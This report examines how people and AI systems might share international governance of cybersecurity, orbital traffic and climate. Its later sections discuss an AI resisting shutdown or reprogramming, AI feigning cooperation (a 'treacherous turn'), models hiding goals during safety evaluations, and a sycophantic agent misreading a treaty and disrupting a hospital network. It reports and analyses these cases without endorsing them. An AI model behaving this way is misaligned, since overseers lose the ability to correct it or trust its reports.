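# Joint Human-AI Governance of Cybersecurity, Space and Climate Mitigation

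## What is joint human-AI governance, and why has it been proposed?

Joint human-AI governance is an arrangement in which people and AI systems each have a defined part in making or carrying out public decisions. It can be mild, as when a ministry has a language model sort its papers before a summit, or extreme, as it would be if a committee gave an AI system a vote. Most of the international proposals concern transnational problems, such as cybersecurity, orbital traffic and greenhouse gas emissions, which no state can solve alone because their causes or effects cross borders.

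Governing with AI is a different job from governing AI, though the two phrases look alike. Governing AI means making rules for the technology. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in Vilnius on September 5, 2024, is an example: states that join it promise to regulate AI through their own laws. *Governance by Design* (2026), a paper on institutions for AI agents, describes it as the first legally binding international treaty on AI, and notes that it creates obligations for states and none for the agents themselves. (An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts through software or machines.)

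Governing with AI means using AI in the work of government. In July 2025, negotiators from nine African countries met at the UN climate campus in Bonn and used an AI tool to set out their priorities and look for common ground, according to the World Economic Forum's *How AI helps diplomats scale inclusion in global climate negotiations* (2025). Using AI is now fairly common within national governments. The OECD (2025), an intergovernmental economic body, analysed 200 uses of AI across 11 areas of government, but found that many initiatives never get past the pilot stage.

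### Why the problems cross borders, and how fast they move

An attacker in one country can route an intrusion through servers in a second and shut down a hospital in a third, and no police force has jurisdiction in all three. Debris from a satellite collision endangers everyone who uses nearby orbits, but one satellite owner cannot order another to move a satellite out of the way. A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet by the same amount wherever it is emitted, so a country that cuts its emissions pays the full cost and gets a small share of the benefit.

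Large groups handle this kind of problem badly. The Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Collective decisions for a planet under pressure* lists some of the reasons: nobody can enforce agreements, participants are too anonymous to reward or punish one another, and they have different goals and resources.

Decisions in the three fields run on very different timescales. Cyber defenders have seconds to hours to make a useful decision, and that time is shrinking. Digital Today reported that when Britain's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's model GPT-5.5 in spring 2026, the model took 10 minutes 22 seconds to complete a reverse-engineering task (working out how a program functions without its source code) that could take a human expert about 12 hours. A conjunction, meaning a predicted close approach between two objects in orbit, usually leaves hours to days to respond. Decisions about emissions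 have effects over decades, since a power station approved this year may still be running ten governments from now. Cyber defenders may therefore have no time for a human check, while climate negotiators have plenty of time but lack agreement.

### How states decide together

A treaty is a written agreement between states that is binding under international law on the states that have accepted it. States can also set up an international organisation, such as the United Nations, with its own legal personality, which means it can own property, sign contracts and bring claims in its own name. Its secretariat is the permanent staff, who prepare papers, run meetings and carry out the member states' decisions.

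The staff do not make major decisions themselves. For example, the UN Secretary-General, who heads the secretariat, intended to appoint an envoy for future generations, and officials drew up terms of reference and a budget. In June 2025 a budget committee of member states declined to fund the post, and the appointment is now "temporarily on hold" (Tilbury, 2026, *Future Generations in Global Governance*).

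Many international meetings decide by consensus, which means the chair declares a decision adopted without a vote if no state objects. A state with doubts can let a text through by keeping quiet, but a single state can block it by objecting. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) lists the main climate treaties as the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement, and describes how the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change supplies the scientific assessments that guide national policy. An AI system could work for the secretariat of an international climate body or negotiate alongside the states, and these roles would give it very different amounts of power.

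### Four roles for an AI system

An AI system can be an adviser that informs a decision, a proxy that speaks for absent people, a delegate that acts within authority people have given it and can withdraw, or a member with a seat or a vote in the decision.

In a hypothetical case, two working satellites owned by companies in different countries have a 1 in 5,000 chance of colliding in 48 hours. Either could move, but moving burns fuel and shortens a satellite's life, so each company would rather the other did it.

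As an adviser, the AI system estimates the odds of a collision, compares the possible manoeuvres and recommends that the first satellite climb a few hundred metres. A duty engineer reads this advice and decides what to do.

In the proxy role, an AI system represents a third country whose weather satellite flies where the debris would go. The country has no tracking network and no representative on the call. Its space agency has instructed the system beforehand to argue for moving early rather than waiting for better data. The companies have agreed to hear this argument but are free to ignore it.

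As a delegate, the system needs no call. The companies agreed months ago that it may order a manoeuvre whenever the odds pass 1 in 10,000 and the fuel cost stays under a cap. It sends the command and notifies the engineers, who have an hour to cancel. (SpaceX's Starlink satellites already dodge without asking a person each time.)

The system is a member of a traffic committee with both companies and their regulators, and the committee decides by consensus which satellite moves.

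| Role | Who can say no | How fast | Who signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | The duty engineer, for any reason | Hours, depending on the engineer | The engineer, for this manoeuvre |
| Proxy | Still the engineer; the third country can only object | Slightly slower, because of the hearing | The engineer, with the objection on file |
| Delegate | The engineers, within the hour; the companies, by withdrawing the authority | Minutes | Whoever approved the standing order months before |
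| Member | Anyone on the committee, including the AI system | As slow as the slowest human member | The committee |

When the AI is a delegate, people approve the rule that allows a manoeuvre, but nobody approves the manoeuvre itself. That will matter a good deal if the manoeuvre causes a crash. The member has the most power of the four roles in the table but may well be the slowest, so the roles do not run neatly from slow to fast. Member is also the only role in which the AI can stop people from acting.

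The Carnegie Council's *An Ethical Grey Zone* (2024), by Eleonore Fournier-Tombs of the United Nations University, divides the subject differently, into AI that supports human deliberation, AI that joins it and AI that replaces it. Supporting is roughly the adviser's role, and joining covers both the proxy and the member. Replacement falls outside joint governance because people no longer take part. The scheme has no obvious place for the delegate, since it only covers deliberation and the delegate's role is to act.

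The member role has been tried least. The closest experiments come from blockchain-based online organisations, where holders of digital tokens vote on proposals. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) reviews five AI governance systems for such organisations, in which the AI acts as a voter, proposer, coordinator, delegate or registrar. None of the five has run in a live organisation with real stakes, and the legal status of an AI voter is unsettled. The paper also warns that outcomes could reflect the preferences of the few companies that operate the models. This concern would be greater in an international body, where other states might see a model's seat as an extra seat for the country that built it.

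### The reasons offered

Speed is the strongest reason to delegate decisions to AI. If an attack takes minutes, a defence that waits for a committee will come too late. Recent models have strengthened this argument. In September 2026, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that OpenAI's model succeeded on 39% of hard challenges in finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware, compared with 17% for its predecessor. OpenAI had said in August that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of capability in Astra, which includes building working exploits for many well-defended systems without human intervention. The evaluator METR reports that capabilities relevant to AI research are also improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

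Speed is a weaker argument for joint governance where institutions are slow for other reasons. Walther (2025), in *Hybrid Intelligence for Holistic UN Governance*, blames slow UN decisions on layers of approval, procurement and reporting. A fast AI system that has to wait for the same approvals will not help much unless someone first gives it the authority to act. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, draws on administrative law for guidance on when to delegate. Legislatures have long given power to agencies that know more than they do and may drift from their original goals, and courts have developed rules on when legislatures can delegate, what they can delegate and which procedures keep agencies in line. Caputo writes about using AI to regulate AI, so applying the analogy to satellites or power grids extends the argument. Caputo's warnings also apply there.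 People may be unable to understand an AI system's decisions or tell whether it serves their interests, and an institution that delegates may lose its legitimacy.

The volume of data is an argument for using AI as an adviser. According to the World Economic Forum article, a climate negotiation can have more than 120 agenda items and over 100,000 pages of documents. Small delegations cannot read it all. Attendance has also grown, from 30,372 delegates at the 2015 climate conference to 54,148 at the twenty-ninth, COP 29, according to UN Today. In Bonn, 91% of participants said that the AI tool had helped them find insights they would have missed, and the reported time spent on coordination fell by 60%. The Bonn figures deserve some caution because they come from feedback after the sessions, with no comparison group, and the people who wrote the article run the startup behind the tool. Still,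 the underlying claim that a machine can read more pages than a delegation of three is modest and hard to dispute.

A more ambitious argument rests on human bias and short-termism. In the United Nations University blog post *AI & Global Governance*, Ziesche (2019) points to common errors in human reasoning, politicians' short horizons and the pull of national interest, and cites the lack of drastic action on climate change as an example of the result. Ziesche writes that many researchers expect AI to be thoroughly rational, and asks whether AI systems should eventually take part in governing institutions, which is the member role. The post also warns that a system might cooperate at first and turn on people later.

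The argument is incomplete because governments often favour the short term when voters and donors reward them for it, and better reasoning does not change those incentives. Today's AI systems also carry human bias. According to the Stockholm Resilience Centre publication, simulations built on language models reproduce bias in their training data and can flatten the views of marginalised groups. Short-termism is therefore at most a reason to use AI as an adviser that spells out long-term harms, or as a proxy with a particular brief. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) describes an AI representative that could act as a "trustee", pursuing people's best interests even when these diverge from their immediate preferences. (The paper's "delegate" is a representative who votes as people say they want, unlike the delegate in the satellite case.) Someone would still have to decide what people's best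 interests are, which is usually what the politicians were already arguing about.

*AI Agents in Global Governance* (Albrecht, 2025) describes a "perspective deficit" in multilateral bodies, which seldom hear from communities in conflict zones, the very young or the very old. AI agents could act as proxies for these groups and answer questions about policies that do not exist yet, which a survey of existing opinion cannot do. Albrecht's conditions are that the people represented must know about their proxy and be able to opt out, and that the proxy must add to their own participation rather than replace it, because taking part is a right as well as a source of information.

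*Habermolt* (2026) proposes a similar safeguard for online deliberation, in which a person writes their own input, an agent speaks for them while they are away, and they can later inspect and correct what it said. A herder without an internet connection can still do this if someone later brings them the transcript, but people who are not yet born, whom Albrecht also mentions as candidates for AI proxies, cannot. An AI envoy for future generations would probably cost less than the human one that member states declined to fund, but those states would still have to agree on who instructs it.

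### The trouble with "human in the loop"

Officials often describe the human's role in shared decisions as "in the loop" if a person approves each action, "on the loop" if a person watches and can step in, and "out of the loop" otherwise. "In the loop" covers people with very different abilities to check an action. In the satellite example, it describes an engineer who has two days, independent tracking data and a colleague to consult, as well as one who has 90 seconds and a button marked "approve".

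*Human-AI Governance (HAIG)* (Engin, 2025) replaces the label with three sliding scales: decision authority (who decides), process autonomy (how much human involvement is needed to carry out the decision) and accountability (who answers for the outcome). A system can be high on one scale and low on another. Many banks, for instance, let fraud-detection software run largely by itself but tightly limit what it may decide. The delegate in the satellite case has high autonomy but has authority only within its limits, and the companies remain accountable.

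The scales can also reveal when a system's role drifts. Engin and Hand (2025), in *Towards Adaptive Categories*, give the example of credit-scoring tools that lenders officially classed as decision support, even after the tools were making the decisions in practice because human reviewers increasingly deferred to them. They illustrate the same drift with an emergency-dispatch system. At first, human dispatchers decide and everyone knows who is responsible. As the system takes on more in real time, responsibility spreads among dispatchers, developers and city managers.

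Some points on the scales matter more than others. Engin identifies four main thresholds, where the old way of supervising stops working:

- People stop checking every output and start checking samples.
- They trust the system because its results hold up, no longer because they understand its workings.
- The system stops informing decisions and starts making them.
- Several systems begin to interact, so that testing each one alone is no longer enough.

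A satellite operator that receives more collision warnings than its engineers can review would cross the first threshold. Two operators whose satellites dodge automatically, and might steer into each other, have crossed the last. Organizations can also move back toward human control, as several large online platforms did when they brought back human moderators after their automated systems wrongly removed too much content.

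The same criticism applies to the four roles, which are also categories. An adviser whose advice nobody ever rejects is effectively a delegate. The roles are useful for describing the arrangement an institution intended, and Engin's questions for finding out how it works in practice. Engin and Hand want to keep categories but base them on the scales.

It is not yet known how well the framework predicts governance failures. Engin acknowledges that it is a conceptual scheme, with no long-term data on whether governance fails at the thresholds and no validated way to measure authority, autonomy or accountability. Engin also leaves its use at the international level to later research. The questions are harder at that level because, when two satellites belong to companies in different countries, the answers to "who decides" and "who answers" may differ under each country's law.

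## What roles have been proposed for AI systems in international bodies?

Most proposals for AI in international bodies give the system work to do and leave the decision with people. Diplomats and UN staff already use AI advisers. AI proxies have reached the pilot stage, with two computer-generated characters that stand in for people caught up in the war in Sudan. The AI member is still only an argument, and a contested one. (Proposals for AI delegates mostly concern agents that would act for a single state, in one version under a duty to obey its treaties.)

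### Advisers

UN Today lists four ways a language model can help a delegation: as an assistant that carries out a task, a critic that reviews finished work, a second opinion to compare with the delegation's own, or a consultant that advises on the information it receives. UN bodies are also developing tools that condense member states' written submissions, summarise positions in plenary as delegates speak, take notes and translate.

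When an AI system summarises states' comments, delegates still make the decisions, but it is often unclear who checks the summary. Suppose 190 states comment on a draft text and the chair reads a four-page digest. The digest determines which objections the chair sees individually and which are reduced to "some delegations raised concerns". Secretariat staff have always quietly held this power, but a delegate who feels unfairly treated can argue with them in person.

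Small delegations stand to gain the most from AI, since tools that translate in real time or summarize long documents would do some of the work of staff they cannot send. The UN climate convention's Technology Mechanism runs an initiative, AI4ClimateAction, to help small island states and the least developed countries use AI. But UN Today reports that delegations, particularly from developed countries, are now equipping their negotiators with such tools, which may be widening the gap between delegations for now.

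A small group of companies and research institutions, mainly in the Global North, dominates AI development. A small delegation that relies on one of their models may have nobody who can tell when it is wrong, so the states that most need the help are the least able to check it. The supplier may also come from a country on the other side of the negotiation. Open-source models would reduce dependence on these suppliers, as would the Global AI Fund that a UN advisory body has proposed to pay for infrastructure, data and training. But a delegation using a free model would still need someone with the time and skill to check its output.

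Researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center presented a plan for using AI to support negotiators, called MOVE 37, in India in February 2026. Digital Watch's *How AI Is Transforming Diplomacy and Conflict Management* (2026) describes software agents that would gather and check sources, a dashboard that would track each party's position, and a "strategy sandbox" where negotiators would try out moves before the talks. Gabriela Ramos, a former UNESCO official, said AI could have helped in the talks on UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, which involved 193 countries and 55,000 comments, by mapping where each country stood.

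Charlie Posniak, one of the researchers, named three difficulties: the parties keep reacting to one another, some deliberately misstate their positions, and success is hard to define when many parties want different things. A model that takes every opening statement at face value will record some false positions as real ones.

The speakers agreed that human authority must stay central, but they seemed to differ about the AI adviser's purpose. Michael McQuade, who runs the project, spoke of competitive leverage, while Ramos said that nobody should build the tools to "beat the person in front of me". The difference matters for transnational problems because one adviser working for the secretariat can look for a deal that everyone can accept, while thirty advisers working for thirty delegations may just make each delegation better at holding out.

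Walther's broader plan for the UN, called "hybrid intelligence", pairs AI with "natural intelligence", which consists of four human capacities (aspirations, emotions, thoughts and sensations) at four levels, from the individual to the planet. Officials planning to use AI would check the resulting 16-cell grid to see which kinds of human judgement their design left out.

One of Walther's cases suggests the kind of problem this rather abstract grid could help identify. In Boa Vista, Brazil, the UN refugee agency ran a WhatsApp chatbot that gave reliable information to more than 10,000 displaced Venezuelans. Users found it accurate but cold, so the agency added a way to reach a person. In another case, officials in Costa Rica test budget changes on a simulator that covers 169 development targets. Critics there warn that it assumes the preferences of an "average citizen" and may overlook marginalised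 groups.

Walther proposes that AI flag possible treaty violations and that human experts judge whether the evidence is credible and what response would be proportionate. People would make the decisions at every stage, and human oversight would be mandatory wherever lives or rights were at stake. Walther warns that busy officers may stop challenging convincing outputs (automation bias) and that frontline staff may not know who signs off on a disputed recommendation. Walther calls for clear lines of accountability but does not specify them.

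The evidence for the plan is thin. Walther reports that maize and millet yields in Nepal rose by an average of 12% between 2020 and 2023, after a UN agency and local cooperatives combined AI climate projections with farmers' own calendars. Walther gives no figures for similar villages that did not take part, so good weather could explain the rise.

### Proxies for people who are not in the room

Albrecht suggests that international organisations could use AI proxies in three ways, with officials making the decisions in every case. Organisations could use the proxies to survey needs in places too dangerous to visit, to let negotiators practise with them, and to hold virtual dialogues between groups in conflict before officials try a policy on the real groups.

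Albrecht (2025), in *Does the United Nations need agents?*, tested the idea with two personas. "Ask Amina" simulates a middle-aged woman in the Metche refugee camp in Chad, and "Ask Abdalla" simulates a commander in the Rapid Support Forces, the paramilitary group that many of the refugees fled. For each, an AI agent that Albrecht calls an "anthropologist" gathered several dozen surveys, reports and studies, along with a similar amount of literature, folklore, religious texts, local news and social media. When a user asks a question, software finds the relevant passages, a language model writes an answer in character, and a video avatar speaks it.

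Albrecht tested whether Amina resembled real refugees by asking the persona 20 questions from four surveys that were not in the library. An answer counted as correct if it matched the most common answer among the people surveyed. Amina got 16 right, or 80%.

That is less impressive than it sounds. Twelve of the 20 were yes-or-no questions, and for ten of those the correct answer was yes. Someone who knew nothing about Chad and said yes every time would have got ten right. Amina got eight. In both cases where the correct answer was no, the persona said yes. It claimed to have had some schooling, when 77% of the women surveyed had none, and it said its children had attended school in Sudan in 2023, when 54% of households said theirs had not. (The other two errors were about anaemia and measles vaccination, where Amina was unsure.)

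Amina did better on the remaining eight questions, which were open or multiple-choice, and was marked correct on all of them. But the marking was generous. When asked which of four hazards it had met on the road to Chad, the persona named three and got the point. Some questions also overlapped, including two differently worded ones about whether most of the refugees were women and children. Albrecht calls the test a preliminary pilot and notes that the persona may answer differently when asked the same question again.

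The scoring rule is a problem for a proxy because it rewards the majority's answer. In one survey, 58% of respondents had borrowed money, so Amina says yes, and her answer leaves out the 42% who had not. People in camps disagree, as in any other community, and a single character cannot represent both sides. A few dozen personas in the right proportions might, but somebody would have to choose those proportions.

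Albrecht did not score the Abdalla persona. In a mock negotiation over aid convoys, it insisted on military escorts but offered joint inspection teams with neutral observers. Albrecht then had the two personas discuss what would make life better in the region, and found "surprising points of agreement" on food, health care, education and the safety of women and children. They may have agreed because both ran on OpenAI's language models, which tend to be agreeable. A real commander in the Rapid Support Forces, which Human Rights Watch has accused of crimes against humanity, seems unlikely to tell a refugee that her comments "resonate". A mediator who had practised only on Abdalla might therefore be unprepared for a real negotiation. Albrecht recognises this danger and says that developers must check a persona against the known behaviour and statements of real people.

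Aid workers, mediators and development experts tried the AI refugee personas at a workshop in May 2025, and many disliked the idea. *The role of AI Agents in humanitarian action* (Albrecht, 2025) reports that one participant asked why anyone would present refugees as AI creations when millions of real ones "can tell their stories". Others feared that the personas would play down real suffering or reinforce the biases of staff who never met a refugee. Participants also saw some uses, such as helping aid workers examine their own assumptions before they visit a camp. 404 Media's *The UN Made AI-Generated Refugees* pointed out that the UN itself counts dehumanisation among the major problems refugees face.

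Amina is a character that outsiders wrote about refugees, and the working paper strongly recommends that refugee-led organisations from Darfur review the character and have the power to approve or change it. Albrecht reports no reactions from refugees, which is a serious gap.

The main objection is that a simulation may displace the people it stands for. Albrecht answers that a survey may be impossible during a war or an epidemic, and a persona may then be better than no data. Ordinary surveys also have faults, such as untrained interpreters and respondents who say what they think an aid agency wants to hear. This is a fair defence of the persona as a supplement.

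It works less well where the persona is the only source. An official who knows there are no data may be cautious, but may feel informed after a fluent conversation with Amina. Persona surveys also cost a fraction of what real ones do, so an agency short of money might stop paying for real ones. Albrecht says personas should supplement in-person surveys but can sometimes replace them, for example where the risk is high. Humanitarian agencies do much of their work in such places, so replacing in-person surveys could become the norm.

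The proposals also do not specify whether a delegate could question the proxy in a formal meeting, whether its statement would go on the record beside those of states, or what would happen if the community it spoke for disowned it.

### A world council without AI members

In *Building trust in AI through a new global governance framework*, Yu proposes that governments, research laboratories and standards bodies set up a World Council for Cooperative Intelligence to keep AI systems safe and compatible across borders. AI would make no decisions in the council. The council would harmonise and validate standards from organisations such as the International Organization for Standardization, and each country would add its own rules for sectors such as health or defence to a common core. Yu calls the arrangement a "digital World Trade Organization for algorithms".

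The World Economic Forum published the article as Yu's personal opinion, not as a Forum plan. The proposal is an example of governing AI, as this report uses the term, because the council would oversee AI systems. Yu does not explain who would vote, whether laboratories would have as much say as governments, or what would happen to a country that ignored the council. If the laboratories included those of AI companies, these companies would be represented on the council well before any AI system was.

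### The argument for a seat

Ziesche goes much further. The 2019 post mentions an earlier proposal for an International Artificial Intelligence Organization, modelled on existing intergovernmental bodies, and suggests exploring whether AI systems should take an "active and equal" part in governing institutions. The argument has three premises:

1. AI systems may come to have moral status, meaning that their interests matter for their own sake, and perhaps personhood.
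2. Governments that exclude a community do not last, and AI systems may soon be such a community.
3. AI systems may reason better than people, with their biases and short horizons.

An AI member would make decisions together with the human members. Ziesche says the practicalities will be complex and leaves them open, including which system would get the seat, who would choose it and how many votes it would have.

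Nobody can reliably tell whether an AI system has experiences, so claims that AI systems have moral status can be neither confirmed nor dismissed. Even if they do, moral status doesn't by itself confer a vote, as the case of young children shows. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (Brensing, 2026) separates moral status from legal agency, which is the capacity to hold rights and duties, make contracts and face liability. Companies have legal agency without moral status, while animals may have only moral status. The gap between moral status and a formal role is wider still in international bodies. The UN's members are states, and no individual has a seat there in their own right. If AI systems had interests that mattered, a human proxy should probably represent them.

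The premise about exclusion draws on human history, in which excluded groups resented their treatment and eventually became strong enough to act on it. Ziesche gives no reason to expect an AI system to feel such resentment. Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, offer a version of the argument that does not depend on resentment.

They imagine AI systems that are at least as capable as people and have goals that their makers did not intend. Under present law such a system is a company's property. The company will want to switch it off or reprogram it as soon as something better behaved is available. The system will have reason to resist, whatever its goal, because it cannot pursue the goal once it is off. Each side then does best to disable the other first, even though both would be better off at peace. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can be shown with made-up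 numbers, where the first in each pair is the payoff to people and the second the payoff to the AI system:

| | AI system keeps the peace | AI system attacks |
|---|---|---|
| People keep the peace | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| People attack | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the AI system doesn't attack, people get 4 by attacking and 3 by not attacking. If it does attack, people get 1 by attacking and 0 by not attacking. People do better by attacking in either case, and the same holds for the AI system. Both therefore attack and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if neither attacked.

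Salib and Goldstein argue that several obvious remedies fail. Threatening an AI system with punishment adds little, because it already expects people to switch it off. An agreement between people and AI systems not to destroy each other is unenforceable, because nobody would be left to sue after a breach. A legal right not to be switched off arbitrarily is not credible, because people cannot prove that they will still honour it when AI systems are more powerful. Such a right also benefits one side only by making the other worse off.

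Ordinary contracts have a better chance. People might, for example, provide computing power in return for a cure for a cancer. Each deal benefits both sides and is small enough for a court to enforce. If the prospect of many such deals raises the payoff for mutual peace from 3 to 10, keeping the peace is better than attacking a peaceful partner for a payoff of 4. With these numbers, attacking is still the better choice against a partner who is about to attack, so trade makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it. The argument also requires people to have something worth selling. Salib and Goldstein think people will have it for longer than many expect, because very productive AI systems would gain by leaving lesser tasks to them.

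To trade, AI systems would need rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm done to them. Salib and Goldstein argue only for these rights and call political rights "probably superfluous". Their reasoning may even count against giving an AI system a seat on a committee. Influence there is more or less fixed, so human members would lose whatever influence an AI member gained, and Salib and Goldstein say that rights of this kind do not reduce conflict. The best available version of Ziesche's premise about exclusion therefore supports economic rights rather than a vote.

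The premise about better reasoning has gained the most plausibility since 2019, because AI systems now reason far better than they did then. But political philosophers object that knowing better does not give someone the right to rule, and David Estlund calls the assumption that it does the "expert/boss fallacy". For example, a doctor may be right that a patient should stop smoking but has no authority to order it.

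States give power to unelected experts, such as central bankers and constitutional judges. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that this works because those who hand over the power can watch how the experts use it, judge the results and take the power back. Rost then imagines an AI system vastly more capable than people holding authority, and tests this arrangement against six requirements: legitimacy, accountability, the ability to correct or stop the system, freedom from domination, limits on its scope, and resilience under stress.

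The arrangement has structural failures on four of the six. Rost thinks better design could limit its scope and make it more resilient. The two more fundamental failures are that citizens could not follow the reasons for its decisions and could not effectively contest its power, which would leave them dominated even if it never harmed them. Safeguards that normally back one another up would also weaken together, because they all depend on people being able to oversee the system.

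Rost writes about superintelligence, and giving a current model one vote would be a much smaller step. The philosopher Joseph Raz's account of authority could justify such a role for a more limited system. He holds that an authority is legitimate when following it helps people do what they already have reason to do. They need not understand its reasoning as long as they can judge its record, and how soon they can judge it varies by field. A committee that manages satellite traffic could count near misses and wasted fuel within months, but a member that voted on emissions policy might be wrong for forty years before anyone could be sure. The argument from ability is therefore much stronger for satellite traffic than for climate, which was Ziesche's example.

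Even with a good record, an AI member would lack democratic authorisation. An ambassador votes on instructions from a government, which can recall the ambassador, and in a democracy voters can replace the government. An AI system that voted on its own judgement would not be accountable to voters in this way. If someone instructed it, the seat would in effect belong to them, and the AI system would be their delegate.

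### Good behaviour, copies and owners

In 2019, Ziesche warned that AI systems might feign cooperation, a danger the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a "treacherous turn". The danger was mostly theoretical then, but Salib and Goldstein cite later experiments in which AI models concealed their goals during safety evaluations and resisted attempts to change them. These findings undermine the most natural safeguard, a few years' probation with a seat but no vote. Probation would show whether the system gave good advice but reveal little about how it would use a vote, since a system that behaved well only while people were testing it would pass.

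The ease of copying AI systems causes a different difficulty. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, points out in *Should AIs be people too?* (2026) that a developer can turn one AI system into thousands or millions of near-identical versions overnight. The principle of one person, one vote assumes that nobody can mass-produce persons. An international body could allow one vote per system, but it would have to define a single system. Two copies of a model with different instructions might count as one member or two, and a company that wanted more votes would argue for two.

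A company that runs an AI member of an international body could replace the model as well as tilt its preferences. In early 2026, when OpenAI replaced its 4o model with newer versions, some users campaigned to save it. If 4o had held a seat in an international body, OpenAI's product decision would have changed that body's membership. States could insist on keeping one version permanently, but it would become more outdated every year. They could also build and run their own model, but they would have to agree on how to train it, and would carry their policy disputes into the choice of training data.

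### Legal personality without a seat

An AI system could have legal personality, as a company does, without any voting rights. Brensing proposes using existing company law to do this. An AI system would act through an operating company with a fixed purpose, which could own assets, sign contracts and appear in court. A human-controlled holding company above it would have formal liability, a veto and the power to shut the system down. Brensing considers Cyprus, Malta and Ireland suitable places for the structure, and a pilot with EU limited companies is in development.

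The usual objection is that the AI company would become a liability shield. A firm could set up such a company, have it take risks that the firm would not take in its own name, and let it go bankrupt when something went wrong. Brakel makes this argument, and Brensing acknowledges that the same concern helped defeat a 2017 European Parliament proposal for "electronic persons". Brensing replies that today's arrangements hide responsibility more effectively because they spread it across developers, operators and data providers. An operating company would give an injured person one clear defendant, and courts can hold the people behind a company liable if they used it to evade legal obligations. Having a clear defendant would help, but how much depends on how much money the company holds.

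Brensing presents the plan as cooperation between people and AI, but the plan's holding company keeps the power to switch the system off. Salib and Goldstein trace conflict between people and AI to the owner having that power. Keeping this power makes the plan safer for people to try with today's systems, but it would give a powerful and misaligned system less reason to avoid conflict.

In May 2026, Argentina's president, Javier Milei, sent the Senate a bill for a new category of company that AI would operate, according to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* (2026). Milei calls these companies "non-human corporations", but the bill still requires a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability, as Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in July in *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans*. In September, Milei promised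 "limited liability" for AI companies before the UN and business audiences in New York, as El Mostrador's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026) reported. It is unclear how this promise fits with the promoter's unlimited liability.

Experts told the news agency EFE that the bill was a leap into the void that would make Argentina a "laboratory of artificial impunity", as reported in ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026). The historian Yuval Noah Harari also warned against the bill, and Gestión's *Milei entra en disputa por su defensa en otorgar personalidad jurídica* (2026) covered his subsequent public quarrel with Milei. Milei has conceded that letting AI systems use independent judgement in unpredictable settings carries real risks.

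Pope Leo XIV objects on principle to legal personality for AI. Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* reports that he told AI scientists at the Vatican on October 30, 2026, "Machines are tools, not persons." He said that rights or legal personhood for AI could obscure human responsibility and leave people harmed by it "to confront a faceless entity". Brensing would answer that a company with a legal address is less faceless than a chain of suppliers. The Pope's objection is harder to answer when the human behind the company is a nominee who signs whatever the system produces. Public opinion is closer to the Pope's view. Brakel cites a June 2026 poll in which 77% of registered voters said that AI should always be a tool under human control, while 11% said that advanced systems should eventually be eligible for rights or personhood.

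None of this would bring an AI system much closer to a seat at the UN, whose members are states. However, an AI-run company in Buenos Aires could hire lobbyists to influence the delegations that vote there. Harari warned that companies like this, with no human running them, could lobby politicians and sue people.

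## Could states bind their AI agents to a treaty?

When a ministry delegates a task such as defending the power grid to an AI agent, other states cannot easily tell what limits, if any, the agent has.

*Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025) proposes that states write limits on AI agents into a treaty and that each state build its agents to respect them. A treaty-following agent carries out its state's instructions but refuses any action that would breach the named treaty. Officials still set the agent's goals, as long as those goals are lawful under the treaty. The proposal adapts "law-following AI", which O'Keefe and others developed for domestic law. It applies mainly to new treaties about AI, such as a ban on agents attacking critical infrastructure, but could extend to treaties on trade, cyberwarfare or the environment.

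Maas and Olasunkanmi treat the treaty's text as a technical constraint on the agent, which is not a party to the treaty and has no duties under it. The constraint is comparable to a speed limiter in a lorry, which works whether or not the driver respects the law. They thought the agents of 2025 were too brittle to be bound this way and had more capable successors in mind.

### An order to disable a network

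Suppose States A and B have signed a cyber agreement with the clause "No party shall disrupt the operation of a hospital." Criminals are attacking A's power grid from rented servers in B. An officer in A tells an AI agent to disable the network that the servers use. While mapping the network, the agent finds that a hospital also uses it for laboratory results and ambulance calls.

Maas and Olasunkanmi describe a loop that the agent could run before it acts:

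1. It looks for treaty problems in the goal and in each step of its plan. Stopping the attack is lawful, but disabling the whole network may not be.
2. It finds the relevant clause and works out the plausible readings. On a narrow reading, the clause bans only attacks aimed at hospitals. On a broad one, it bans any outage that the agent could foresee.
3. If the text does not settle the matter, it consults other sources that the treaty allows, such as a tribunal's rulings, and ranks the readings.
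4. It compares the likelihood of a breach with the legal risk that the treaty accepts.
5. It goes ahead or refuses. If it refuses, it can suggest another plan.

In a made-up example of the fourth step, the agent gives the broad reading a 70% chance of being correct and puts the chance of an outage at the hospital at 40%. The narrow reading permits the plan even if there is an outage, so the risk of a breach is 0.7 × 0.4, or 28%. If the treaty allows a risk of at most 5%, the agent refuses. It then finds a way to cut off only the criminals' servers, with a 2% chance of affecting the hospital. The risk falls to 0.7 × 0.02, or 1.4%, and the agent complies.

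A state could add a third outcome, in which the agent stops and asks a government lawyer. That would make sense when the risk is close to the limit or the facts are unclear, but the grid would remain under attack while the agent waited for an answer.

The result depends heavily on the second and third steps. If sycophancy (a language model's tendency to agree with its user) led the agent to give the broad reading a 10% chance instead of 70%, the original plan would carry a risk of 0.1 × 0.4, or 4%. The agent would then disable the hospital's network, and its record would still show a careful legal analysis.

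### Inspections and loopholes

Security treaties often fail because checking compliance means inspecting information that states want to keep secret. To be sure that state A never orders an attack on a hospital, state B would have to read A's orders. Maas and Olasunkanmi argue that treaty-following agents would ease this problem. If A's agents are designed to refuse such orders, B has less need to see the orders and can focus on checking that the agents are designed this way.

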